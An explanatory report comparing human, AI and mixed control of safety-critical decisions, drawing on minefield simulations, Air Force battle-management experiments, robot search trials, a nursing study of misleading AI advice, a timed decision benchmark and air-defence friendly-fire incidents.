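The human-AI team lost its advantage on maps with uniform terrain because that advantage depends on having both rocky roads to give the person and sandy roads to give the AI. When a map is all rock or all sand, one of them classifies every road, so the team is equivalent to human-only or AI-only classification.

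The researchers compared the 21 arrangements in pairs, 210 in all, to test whether moving from the mixed map to a uniform one affected the two arrangements in each pair by different amounts. They counted a pair only if the difference passed a strict significance test and was at least a small effect. The size requirement matters because with 5,000 runs even trivial differences can be statistically significant.

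Their counts are in the last two columns below. The first two columns come from the midpoints of the accuracy ranges. The "shift" is how far the person's lead over the AI moves from its 4.5-point average on mixed ground.

| Ground | Person's lead over AI | Shift | Pairs that differ in mines hit | Pairs that differ in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandy | −7.5 points | 12 | 146 | 161 |
| Rocky | 12.5 points | 8 | 92 | 135 |
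| Grassy | 10 points | 5.5 | 71 | 135 |
| Swampy | 2.5 points | 2 | 26 | 137 |
| Wooded | 5 points | 0.5 | 38 | 52 |

The mine counts follow the same order as the shift, except for swampy and wooded ground. A reader could therefore have predicted most of the pattern in risk from the accuracy table, without simulating any crossings. The robustness of human-only classification also comes largely from the inputs, because the midpoint of the person's accuracy range varies by 12.5 points between kinds of ground, while the AI's varies by 17.5.

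The pattern in crossing times is harder to predict. Swampy ground hardly changes the person's lead, yet 137 pairs differ in time. Delegation may explain this, because the same rule can give a person more or less of the work depending on the terrain. If the AI handed over every road on which its confidence was below 70% (again an invented threshold), a person would handle all swampy roads, no sandy ones and about 60% of roads on a mixed map. Human-along-the-loop would then be nearly as slow as human-only control on swampy maps and as fast as AI-only control on sandy ones.

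### Why a mixture can fall outside the two extremes

In the September 2025 version, Singh and Szajnfarber found that mixed systems "don't fall between expected bounding cases", which are people alone and AI alone. An analysis of variance, which tests whether group averages differ by more than chance would produce, showed significant effects of the arrangement, the environment, and their interaction. Because of the interaction, the ranking of arrangements on one map may not hold on another.

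The accuracy table shows how a person and an AI can be more accurate together than either is alone. On a map that is half rock and half sand, the person is right 76.25% of the time and the AI 73.75%. If the person takes the rock and the AI takes the sand, they are right 80% of the time. With the roles reversed, they are right only 70% of the time, which is worse than either alone. A designer could cause this simply by misjudging which of them is better on each terrain.

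The mixed arrangement can also take longer than people working alone. If an approver spends five minutes reviewing the AI's answer and an expert then redoes it in 30, the job takes 35 minutes instead of the 30 it would have taken without the AI. If the AI's confidence is usually low, the mixed arrangement is slower overall than people alone and no safer.

Experiments with real people have also produced results outside the range between human-only and AI-only control. In 2023, Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong found that an AI alone spotted fake reviews better than people did, with or without its help, but that people with an AI identified birds better than either did alone. In a 2012 MIT thesis, Alina Griner had people steer a drone by setting waypoints. When they instead marked general areas and an algorithm drew the path, the results were worse than with people alone. When the algorithm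 drew the path first and people edited it, the results were about as good as with people alone, and better in difficult environments.

In the 2025 version of the minefield, people's trust also changed during the crossing. The approver's threshold fell each time the AI was right and rose by 20% after a mine. In AI-along-the-loop, the person's "paranoia" grew with each consecutive road classified as clear and reset when a mine turned up or a road was classified as "not clear". In AI-on-the-loop, the AI needed a 10-point lead in confidence to override the person, twice the lead it needs in the 2026 version.

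These rules matter because enlarging the map in 2025 changed the relative performance of some arrangements a lot, even with the density of mines and the classifiers' confidence held constant. So fatigue can't be the only reason that scale matters. Another reason may be that an approver on a long crossing sees more correct answers and relaxes further. Singh's dissertation reports that some arrangements were sensitive to changes in trust, and recommends testing for this explicitly. The "human approver" in 2025 also differs somewhat from the one in 2026, so a result about one may not apply to the other.

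### Confidence that is always right

The most generous assumption in the 2026 model is that confidence exactly equals accuracy for both people and AI. A classifier with 65% confidence is right 65% of the time, and a tired person's confidence accounts exactly for the effect of fatigue on their accuracy.

Under that assumption, the combined answer in AI-on-the-loop can never be less accurate than the person's own on any road. If the person and the AI agree, it doesn't matter whose answer counts. If they disagree, the AI's answer counts only when it is at least five points more likely to be right. The simulation could not have found otherwise, because this result follows from the rule and the assumption.

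The same assumption protects such arrangements from fatigue. As the person's accuracy falls, so does their stated confidence, and the system uses the AI's answer in more disagreements. A real person who has dropped to 60% accuracy may still feel 75% sure. If the AI is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence, the system would use the person's answer and lose ten points of accuracy. Calibration can't help human-only classification in this way because there is no second opinion to use, which may partly explain why it looked so much worse than AI-on-the-loop on large maps.

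Singh and Szajnfarber acknowledge that real AI models are often convincingly wrong. They point out that the arrangements struggled with changes of environment even in this idealised case. This supports their argument that the problem is real, but it gives little indication of which arrangement would suffer most if the confidence figures were unreliable. Those that depend on comparing confidence could suffer most.

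The model also assumes that a person is always available when the AI delegates, but services with fewer staff than machines can't guarantee this. A mine still causes only delay, although Saliba reports that the last stage of the student competition added explicit lethality.

### What the other teams built

Other teams in the competition worked on the same scenario but used their own simulations, so their figures can't be compared with the ones above. Their designs show what else a team could change without changing the detector.

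Purdue's team let the system learn who should classify which roads. It used a multi-armed bandit, a method that mostly picks the option that has worked best so far but sometimes tries another. This produced the division by terrain mentioned in the previous section. Unlike Singh and Szajnfarber's division, it gives swampy roads to the person, which on their figures would raise accuracy by 2.5 points but take more human time. However, the vehicle learns whether a classification was right only on roads it drives, so if it avoids roads wrongly flagged as mined, the classifier's false alarms may go undetected.

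The University of Virginia's team changed where the drone looks. In *Trusted Artificial Intelligence in Life-Critical and High-Risk Environments*, Durham describes a design with two independent, imperfect predictors, an AI and a human evaluator, and conditions affect each differently. If their errors are independent, a person who is right 75% of the time and an AI that is right 70% of the time would both miss the same mine only 7.5% of the time. A vehicle could use this independence by driving only where both said "clear". It would meet far fewer mines but reject almost half of the safe roads.

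Virginia's system used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error from rewards and penalties, to guide the drone's scanning. The team compared it with four simpler methods, which used either AI-only or human-only detection with one scanning path or several. With the learned method, the vehicle hit mines on 17.4% of steps, compared with 21.63% for the worst method, AI-only detection with several paths. The learned method also had the most consistent results and was best at keeping the vehicle away from ground where detection was unreliable, although 41% of the vehicle's moves still went there.

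The reinforcement learning method took about three times as long as the fastest method, AI-only detection with a single path. It hit the fewest mines per step but not the fewest per crossing on average, so it must have taken more steps than whichever method hit fewer mines per crossing. Troops waiting for a path care about the total for the crossing. If the method with the lower total was also quicker, it was better on both time and mines hit, and the only remaining argument for reinforcement learning would be its consistency.

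Stevens Institute of Technology came closest to comparing people directly with AI. Its team combined route-planning algorithms with Monte Carlo simulation, which ran thousands of crossings under randomly varied conditions, and compared the AI's performance with human-only baselines. The AI-enabled system was more efficient and more resilient in high-risk conditions. As in the larger George Washington model, people alone had no automatic advantage. However, a single human-only baseline depends heavily on how good and how fast the simulated human is, as the change between Singh and Szajnfarber's two models shows. Stevens also kept logs that let people review the AI's decisions after a mission, which could help with later crossings but not the one under review.

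Old Dominion University's team instead tried to help the person judge the AI before the vehicle acted. Its simulation displayed the AI's confidence, adjusted for the terrain. An approver could use such a display, provided the adjustment is accurate and the approver has time to look at it.

No real operators took part in the George Washington simulation. Singh's dissertation presents the testbed as a way to explore different arrangements and identify those worth testing with people. SERC's *Research Highlight* (2025) quotes Saliba on the need for "evaluating approaches with real-world operators".

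## Timed experiments with human operators and current AI models

Singh and Szajnfarber had to assume how fast and how accurate their simulated experts were. Experiments with real operators only partly support the idea that people are slower than machines but make fewer errors. In one US Air Force test, people were slower and less reliable than the best AI tool, and fewer than half of their plans were workable. In a search with robots, a human operator helped the team find more objects but took longer to report them. The trade-off between speed and accuracy is clearest in a comparison of two AI models, one slow and accurate and the other fast and error-prone.

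### Battle plans in seconds

The Air Force experiments are called DASH, short for "Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming". In each one, software companies and military coders spend two weeks in Las Vegas building AI tools for air battle managers, who match aircraft and weapons to targets. Crews work through a simulated battle without the tools, and then crews try the tools. A larger version in 2026, called MASH, combined several tools.

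| Experiment | People without AI | With AI | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | baseline | decisions seven times as fast | similar for people and AI |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | similar; one tool about 70% valid |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | about 19 minutes | under 1 minute | 48% of people's plans workable, 97% of the best tool's |
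| MASH, May 2026 | 1 task in 50–60 minutes | 5 or 6 tasks in the same time | no figures |

The DASH 1 figures come from *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025). The crews did the unaided scenario first and then a similar one with the tools, so practice may explain some of the gain.

The task in DASH 2 was to match weapons to targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the AI produced plans at 400 times the human rate. Col. John Ohlund, who directed the experiments, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) that the machines were 16 times as fast. It isn't clear why the two figures differ so much.

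Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the team behind DASH, warned that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", which is the closest DASH comes to showing an AI that is fast but makes mistakes. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a tool that proposes a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloudy weather, a plan that looks sensible to anyone who hasn't considered the forecast.

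But according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the tools were about as accurate as the people. Both statements can be true if the people's plans also had many errors. Claude didn't say how many of the AI's plans failed, so his remark is evidence only that some did.

Such errors might reduce the time that the 70% tool saves. Suppose it produces ten plans in eight seconds and seven are workable. That is more than twice as many as people would produce in 16 minutes, even if all three of theirs were good, but the commander doesn't know which seven they are. Checking all ten would save time over planning by hand only if each check took less than about 95 seconds. A commander who needs just one good plan and stops at the first would make about 1.4 checks on average, and each could take up to 11 minutes before the time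 saving disappeared. These figures assume that the checks catch every mistake, which is hard when the mistakes are subtle.

More output doesn't necessarily help. Two companies' tools each generated over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At one second per solution, a person would need more than 100 minutes to look through either tool's output.

### How far to trust the 97%

In DASH 3, operators from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base and protecting a drifting Navy ship. In Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Ohlund says that the best tool's plans reached 97% "viability and tactical validity", compared with 48% for people's plans. On these figures, the tool is both faster and more often right than people working alone.

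Ohlund told Breaking Defense that he wanted the test to put the operators under stress and outside their normal training (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*, 2026). Most knew air operations, but the problems also involved space, cyber and naval forces. One relatively junior operator had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. The operators and the machines received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, and the operators often forgot or misremembered parts of it.

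The best tool's developers had also reworked all the data, including the spreadsheets and written guidance, into a form it could use, so it might do worse with raw data. A crew might do much better than 48% on a familiar task. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

The comparison is also uneven because it sets the best of several tools (97%) against the people as a group (48%). The best human crew may have done better than 48%, and the other tools presumably did worse than 97%. One operator, Lt. Ashley Nguyen, called some of the AI's plans "about 80% solutions" that gave her a starting point.

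The simulation couldn't fully represent weather either, so staff announced airfield closures and delays by hand. Errors like choosing an infrared weapon when cloud would block its sensor may therefore have had little chance to show up. Ohlund reported that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output, but that definition doesn't cover this kind of error.

The Air Force set the problems, commissioned the tools and judged the plans itself. Its 711th Human Performance Wing had collected the data on operators in DASH 2. Henley doesn't say who rated the DASH 3 plans, how they defined "tactically valid" or whether they knew which plans came from machines. She also doesn't say how many plans they rated, so 97% could mean 32 out of 33. The gap is large enough that the tool probably did outperform these operators on these problems, but the 97% figure doesn't establish how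 often its plans would be valid in a real battle.

### From one step to a whole task

Generating plans is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan. MASH chained together one AI tool that identified objects of interest, a second that matched forces to them and a third that generated plans. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), a battle manager says his team needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task without AI and could do five or six tasks in that time with AI.

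That is a much smaller gain than the 400-fold difference in DASH 2. A likely explanation, based on the total-time formula, is that the tools speed up only part of the job and people still do the rest. But one person's estimate is weak evidence for the exact size of the gain.

Errors can also build up along a chain of tools. If three tools are each right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 91% of the time. If each is right only 70% of the time, all three are right 34% of the time. Ohlund's team was still analysing the data when he described MASH. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* covers a further DASH experiment in July 2026. It describes software that assessed runs with and without the tools in real time, but gives no times or error rates.

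None of these experiments tested AI-only control, because a person always made the final decision. By Baum and Laux's definition, that person is in the loop. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, however, Ohlund describes a human on the loop as someone who makes the final decisions after a computer has made, ranked and ordered all the recommendations. An officer who had to approve every strike could count as "on the loop" in his sense.

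### What an operator adds to a team of robots

An older field experiment came closer to removing the human operator. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) compared robots that explored on their own with similar robot teams directed by an operator. The robots came from a team that had tied for the top score in the Subterranean Challenge, a US military research contest in which robots search tunnels and caves for objects such as ropes, backpacks and mannequins that represent survivors.

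The researchers first reviewed four hour-long cave runs, in which operators had steered the robots by hand less than 4% of the time. They then ran 12 controlled 30-minute missions, each with 16 objects to find. Two operators, each with about 100 previous runs, could direct the robots in six missions and had to leave them alone in the other six.

| | Operator may direct robots | Robots direct themselves |
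|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| From detection to operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| From review to report | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Safety-related events | 2 | 3 |

The robots' total of 81 may be slightly too high. The mission lists show 79 objects found within the half hour, and the robots seem to have detected the other two too late to score.

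Most of the difference comes from one pair of missions, in which the operator's team found 14 objects and the robots alone found seven. An added obstacle had left only a narrow gap, which the robots couldn't get through without help. In the other five pairs, the teams found a total of 76 objects with an operator and 74 without.

The faster team also varied by course. On one course, the operator's team detected its 15th object after 18.5 minutes, while the robots alone took over 27 minutes. On another, both teams found all 16 objects, and the robots alone finished almost four minutes earlier.

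The operator often delayed reporting. In one mission, the directed robots detected the mannequin after 43 seconds, but the operator didn't report it until almost 14 minutes into the mission. The robots working alone on the same course took over four minutes to detect it, but the report went out in less than eight minutes.

This may exaggerate how much directing the robots hurt the operators' performance. The researchers hadn't told the operators to report as fast as possible. Each operator also did the directed mission first and then watched the robots search the same course, so recognising the objects may have been easier the second time.

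Even the missions without direction were not under AI-only control, because the operator confirmed every detection. The object detectors were set to miss fewer objects, which led to many false alarms that a person had to filter out. Staff also followed the robots and could press an emergency stop.

The difference between two safety events and three could easily be chance, so it doesn't show whether people made the robots safer. One operator recalled an earlier cave run in which people took over because they didn't trust the robots, then rolled them over and damaged them. After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they would intervene less often.

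### When the AI's advice is wrong

A person who confirms an AI's answers adds safety only by noticing wrong ones. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a test of this by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged whether remotely monitored patients were heading for an emergency.

Each participant assessed ten patients from vital signs, lab results and other data, and rated their concern from 0 to 10. Depending on the experimental condition, they had no AI help, a predicted chance of an emergency, notes marking the relevant data, or both the prediction and the notes. The researchers included misleading predictions as well as accurate ones.

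Accurate predictions improved the participants' performance by 50–60%, while the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. The university doesn't explain how it calculated these percentages, but performance could fall by more than 100% if it was measured as the gap between concern for emergency patients and concern for stable ones. In an invented example, nurses without AI rate their concern at 7 for emergency patients and 4 for stable ones on average, a gap of 3. If misleading predictions change those ratings to 5 and 5.5, the gap falls by 117%, to −0.5, and the nurses are more concerned about the stable patients.

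If the two percentages use the same scale, it takes about two accurate predictions to make up for one that is badly wrong. An AI that is right 95% of the time would still raise average performance, but the average would not show how badly people did in the other 5% of cases. The tradeoff also depends on how much harm the wrong predictions cause. Missing one patient's cardiac arrest may matter more than slightly better judgement about many patients who were never in danger.

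The explanatory notes did little to protect people from a wrong prediction, even when the notes didn't support it. Rayo said the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away". This is a problem for the approver in Singh and Szajnfarber's first minefield model, who trusts the AI whenever its confidence is high enough. Showing the approver the drone footage as well might not help much if a confident wrong answer appeared beside it.

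Overseers can also trust an AI too little, as the airport screeners did when they dismissed 42% of a detector's correct alarms. In the nurse study, neither the nurses nor the algorithm was better in every case, so the results don't support the idea that human-only control is always safer. Most participants were students, though, and experienced nurses might resist bad advice more. The university gives no decision times, so it is unclear whether people who took longer were harder to mislead.

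### Decisions that go out of date

The DASH and nurse results are based on whether each judgement was right for the situation the person or machine was given. In practice, the situation may have changed by the time an answer arrives. *StreamDecisionBench* tests how AI models handle such changes by measuring the share of time for which the decision in force is correct.

One of its scenarios is a support call in which the recorder has to pause while a customer reads out card details. If a model correctly answers "pause" but takes two seconds, the old decision stays in force and the recorder captures two seconds of card details, yet an ordinary accuracy test would count the answer as fully correct.

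The benchmark has eight artificial scenarios, two each for software debugging, an assembly station, support calls and a presenter controlling slides by voice. Each scenario has 60 updates, and written rules determine the right decision after each one. The researchers sent an update every two seconds, recorded the answers and response times, and calculated how the same answers would have performed if updates had arrived at intervals from half a second to eight seconds. The timed score averages over this range, with equal weight for each doubling of the interval.

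| Model | Typical response time | Accuracy without a clock | Timed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, low reasoning | 2.35 s | 99.9% | 49.5% |
| Terra, low reasoning | 2.13 s | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| Terra, no reasoning | about 1.4 s | 81.9% | 55.5% |
| Luna, low reasoning | 2.44 s | 89.9% | 45.5% |
| Luna, no reasoning | about 1.3 s | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Jev | 0.23 s | 62.4% | 58.5% |

Astra, Terra and Luna are OpenAI models, and Jev is a commercial model made for quick decisions. Astra almost never gave a wrong answer, but its decision was stale 47% of the time, meaning it was right for an earlier situation but wrong for the current one. Jev's decisions were stale less than 4% of the time, but errors of judgement made them wrong 35% of the time.

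A short formula explains how Jev could win. If the right decision changes every T seconds and a model takes L seconds to answer, the old decision stays in force for L seconds after each change. As long as L is shorter than T,

share of time correct ≈ accuracy without a clock × (1 − L / T)

With the accuracy and response times of Astra and Jev, this gives:

| Right decision changes every | Astra | Jev |
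|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 53% | 60% |
| 6 seconds | 61% | 60% |
| 20 seconds | 88% | 62% |
| 60 seconds | 96% | 62% |

So the fast model does better than the accurate one only when the right decision changes more often than about every six seconds. The estimates agree well with the benchmark. When updates came every eight seconds and the right decision changed about every 20 seconds on average, Astra was correct 87.5% of the time and Jev 61.6%.

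Jev's overall lead therefore depends on how much weight the fastest updates get. If the average leaves out intervals shorter than one second, Astra and both versions of Terra rank above Jev. A buyer would need to know how quickly decisions go out of date in the actual job before choosing among them.

The same calculation applies to slower human decisions. Suppose a battle changes enough every hour to need a new plan. A planner who takes 19 minutes, as people did in DASH 3, would have the right plan in force at most 68% of the time, even if they never made a mistake. The share of plans that are workable does not account for this lost time.

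Turning off reasoning improves a model's score only if the extra speed outweighs the lost accuracy. A model that never made a mistake would have scored 53.5% at Terra's original speed and 65% at its speed without reasoning. That is roughly a fifth more correct time, so Terra's accuracy could fall from 95.8% to about 79% before its score dropped below the original. It fell to 81.9%, and Terra's score rose slightly. Luna benefited even more from its extra speed and would have broken even at about 65% accuracy, but its accuracy dropped to 43.5%, so its score fell.

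Luna's losses without reasoning also varied widely by task. Its timed score fell from 48% to 13% in debugging and from 44% to 20% at the assembly station, but it hardly changed in support calls and voice control. A developer who tested only support calls would have concluded that reasoning was unnecessary.

The best combination of two models had a timed score of 69.5%, higher than that of any single model. In it, a fast model called Perplexity Decider gave a first answer and Astra corrected it a little later. The researchers calculated this score from separate recordings and didn't run the two models together.

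A correction can do harm if it arrives too late. With updates every second, Jev alone was correct 56.7% of the time. When Terra's slower answers could replace Jev's newer ones, accuracy fell to 49.4%, although Terra was far more accurate without a time limit. Rejecting any correction based on an older update brought accuracy back to 56.7%. A human supervisor's corrections would need the same check, since a person may take much longer than Terra to respond.

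## Air defence, where waiting and misidentifying can both kill

In both minefield models, a missed mine only causes delay, but in air defence, waiting too long and misidentifying a target can both kill people. The crew's radar shows an object in the air as a track with a position, height and speed. The crew or its computer has to decide whether the track is a missile, an enemy aircraft or a friendly one.

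In May 1987 an Iraqi jet approached the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The crew didn't fire, and the jet's two missiles killed 37 sailors. Fourteen months later the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

### How long a crew has

The time to decide is whatever remains between detecting a missile and the last useful moment to shoot at it:

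time to decide = time from detection to impact − time the interceptor needs

Slides from a 2004 course on MIT OpenCourseWare give the flight time of an Iraqi Al Hussein missile as six to seven minutes, and that of the shorter-range Al Samoud as three to four. Suppose an Al Samoud flies for 210 seconds, the radar detects it after 60, and the interceptor has to launch 50 seconds before impact (the last two figures are invented). The crew then has 100 seconds between detection and launch.

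Ships can have less time, because the curve of the Earth hides a low missile until it is close. The radar horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height), with heights in metres. A radar 20 metres above the water first detects a missile flying at 5 metres when it is about 28 kilometres away. The missile covers that distance in about 95 seconds just below the speed of sound, and in about 40 seconds at twice the speed of sound. The interceptor must also reach the missile within that time.

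An attacker can further reduce the time available for each decision by launching many missiles at once, which is called a saturation attack. A crew that has 100 seconds and takes 20 to judge each track can judge five. If ten arrive together, the crew must either cut its time to 10 seconds each or leave five undecided. A computer that needs one second per track could classify all ten with 90 seconds to spare. Friendly aircraft nearby also take up the crew's time, since the crew has to rule them out as threats.

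### Who fires in each mode

Patriot is the US Army's main ground-based system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. It has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to a 2017 paper for the think tank CNAS by John Hawley, a psychologist who first worked with Patriot in the late 1970s. The table also includes fully manual control for comparison.

| Mode | Who classifies the track | Who decides to fire | If the person does nothing |
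|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | a person | a person | no shot |
| Semi-automatic | the computer | a person | no shot |
| Automatic | the computer | the computer | the system fires |

Aegis, the combat system on US cruisers and destroyers, offers a similar range, from manual firing to automatic engagement of any track that meets preset conditions.

The last column matters most when a crew is overloaded. A distracted operator may let a missile through in semi-automatic mode, or let the system shoot down a friendly aircraft in automatic mode. The operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode, but is on the loop in automatic mode only if there is time to stop the shot.

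### The Patriot losses of 2003

On 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both crew members. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry.

The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. Patriot's computer found that the Tornado's flight profile matched its criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. A symbol on the crew's screen showed such a missile coming straight at them. The battery then sent an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically with a code, but received no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

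The inquiry found eight contributory factors, most of them outside that minute. The computer's criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, but should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit didn't display. The battery could check one encrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded the simpler codes that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew worked alone, not that the computer did.

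The Army had trained the crew to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". It had taught them to recognise generic threats but had given little attention to false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot. FlightGlobal (2004) also describes a US F-16 firing on a Patriot radar that had targeted it. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reports that one of the two aircraft shot down had been classified as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

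Patriot did very well against real missiles. The Board counted nine that threatened defended areas. Patriot crews engaged all nine, with eight successes and one probable success, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts the share of Patriot engagements that hit friendly aircraft at 18%, which matches two out of eleven.

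Those two mistakes amount to only about one per 20,000 sorties. False alarms are hard to avoid when real threats are rare, as with bombs in baggage. If 1% of friendly flights had failed to answer an IFF signal (an invented rate), there would have been 410 silent friendly flights, compared with nine enemy missiles. Silence alone would then have been very weak evidence of an enemy. The Board says that the encrypted IFF "performed very poorly".

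### When early firing makes sense

Patriot's doctrine of firing early was reasonable for some threats. The MIT slides note that failing to launch could cost thousands of lives, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would cost fewer than ten. Let p be the chance that a track is hostile. If a shot always works, firing saves lives on average when

p × lives at risk on the ground > (1 − p) × lives on a friendly aircraft

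With 1,000 people on the ground and two in the aircraft, a crew should fire whenever p is above about 0.2%. An anti-radiation missile threatens mainly the battery itself. If it would kill ten people there (again an invented figure), p has to exceed 17%. A crew that applies its habits from the first threat to the second will fire far too readily. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003), an account of an Army briefing, suggests that this could have happened. For 12 years the Army had trained Patriot officers mainly on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had faded.

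Waiting can also kill, because an early shot leaves time for a second one. If each interceptor hits 80% of the time, two successive chances stop 96% of missiles. Suppose a track has a 10% chance of being a missile, and waiting would identify a friendly aircraft half the time but give up the second shot. If a friendly aircraft would be carrying two people, waiting saves an average of 0.9 lives in the air. With ten people at risk on the ground, an average of 0.16 more of them die, so waiting saves lives overall. With 1,000 at risk, the average is 16 more deaths, and shooting early is better.

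The Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion without a calculation. Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, which the Board thought necessary for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a sky with more than 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile. It recommended more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The instruments on the USS Vincennes were mostly right, but its crew mistook an airliner for a fighter. Iran Air Flight 655 took off on 3 July 1988 from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, while the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats. A crew member reported a transponder code linked to Iranian F-14s, probably picked up from a military aircraft on the ground. The airliner didn't answer radio warnings. As it approached, crew members told the captain, Will Rogers, that it was descending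 and speeding up, as an attacking fighter might. He authorised the firing of two missiles.

Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing the whole time and sending a civilian code. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the system had worked as designed and suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to distort the data unconsciously. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds to decide after first hearing of a possible threat, more than three times as long as the Patriot crew in Kuwait had.

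The display made the mistake easier to make. The large screens in front of the captain didn't show altitude, so a crew member had to read changing numbers on a small screen and work out whether they were rising or falling. An arrow showing the direction of change might have helped more than another minute to decide. The captain also remembered the Stark, whose crew had waited, and he couldn't know that waiting would be safe this time.

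### USS Gettysburg

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first jet's crew ejected before a missile struck it, and a second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing.

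*How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, The War Zone's account of the Navy's investigation, describes widespread failures. Both IFF and Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of friendly aircraft, had been unreliable for weeks. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and an early-warning aircraft overhead was also having radar problems. The Gettysburg had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had no part in planning that day's strikes. The Navy later found that the IFF problem also affected other Aegis ships, and spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies.

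The crew didn't know their equipment was failing. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), they believed IFF and Link 16 were working and all friendly aircraft had landed. A jet that didn't show up as friendly therefore looked more suspicious than it was.

Even so, the investigators put most of the blame on the captain. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that they called his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and incorrect given all the information available. They also faulted the crew for relying too much on information from the ship's technology. The Navy's summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), also cites a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that people on the cruiser didn't challenge the mistake firmly enough.

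Stopping the shooting also took too long. After the first launch, a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The carrier group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. A supervisor who takes that long to use a veto can't prevent a second launch like this one, which came about a minute after the first.

### Friendly fire in 2026

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war against Iran, Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters. All six aviators survived. US Central Command blamed Kuwaiti air defences, while people familiar with the matter said that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was responsible, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*.

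On 4 December a US F-16 crashed near the coast of Oman after "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. The pilot ejected and was in good condition. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports that the incident followed a series of Iranian drone and missile threats, and that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet directly. A US official confirmed to Toropin (2026) that American forces had fired on the jet (*F-16 crashed in the Mideast after ‘incorrect targeting’ by another US aircraft*). The military was still investigating two days later.

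Both cases show that false alarms remain a danger, but we can learn little from them so far about whether human-only or AI-only control causes more of them. A pilot may have made the decision in each case, possibly with a computer's identification on the screen.

### The rule for attacks that leave no time

US military policy accepts that some attacks are too fast or too numerous for a person to approve each shot. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Senior officials must generally approve such weapons before the military develops or fields them.

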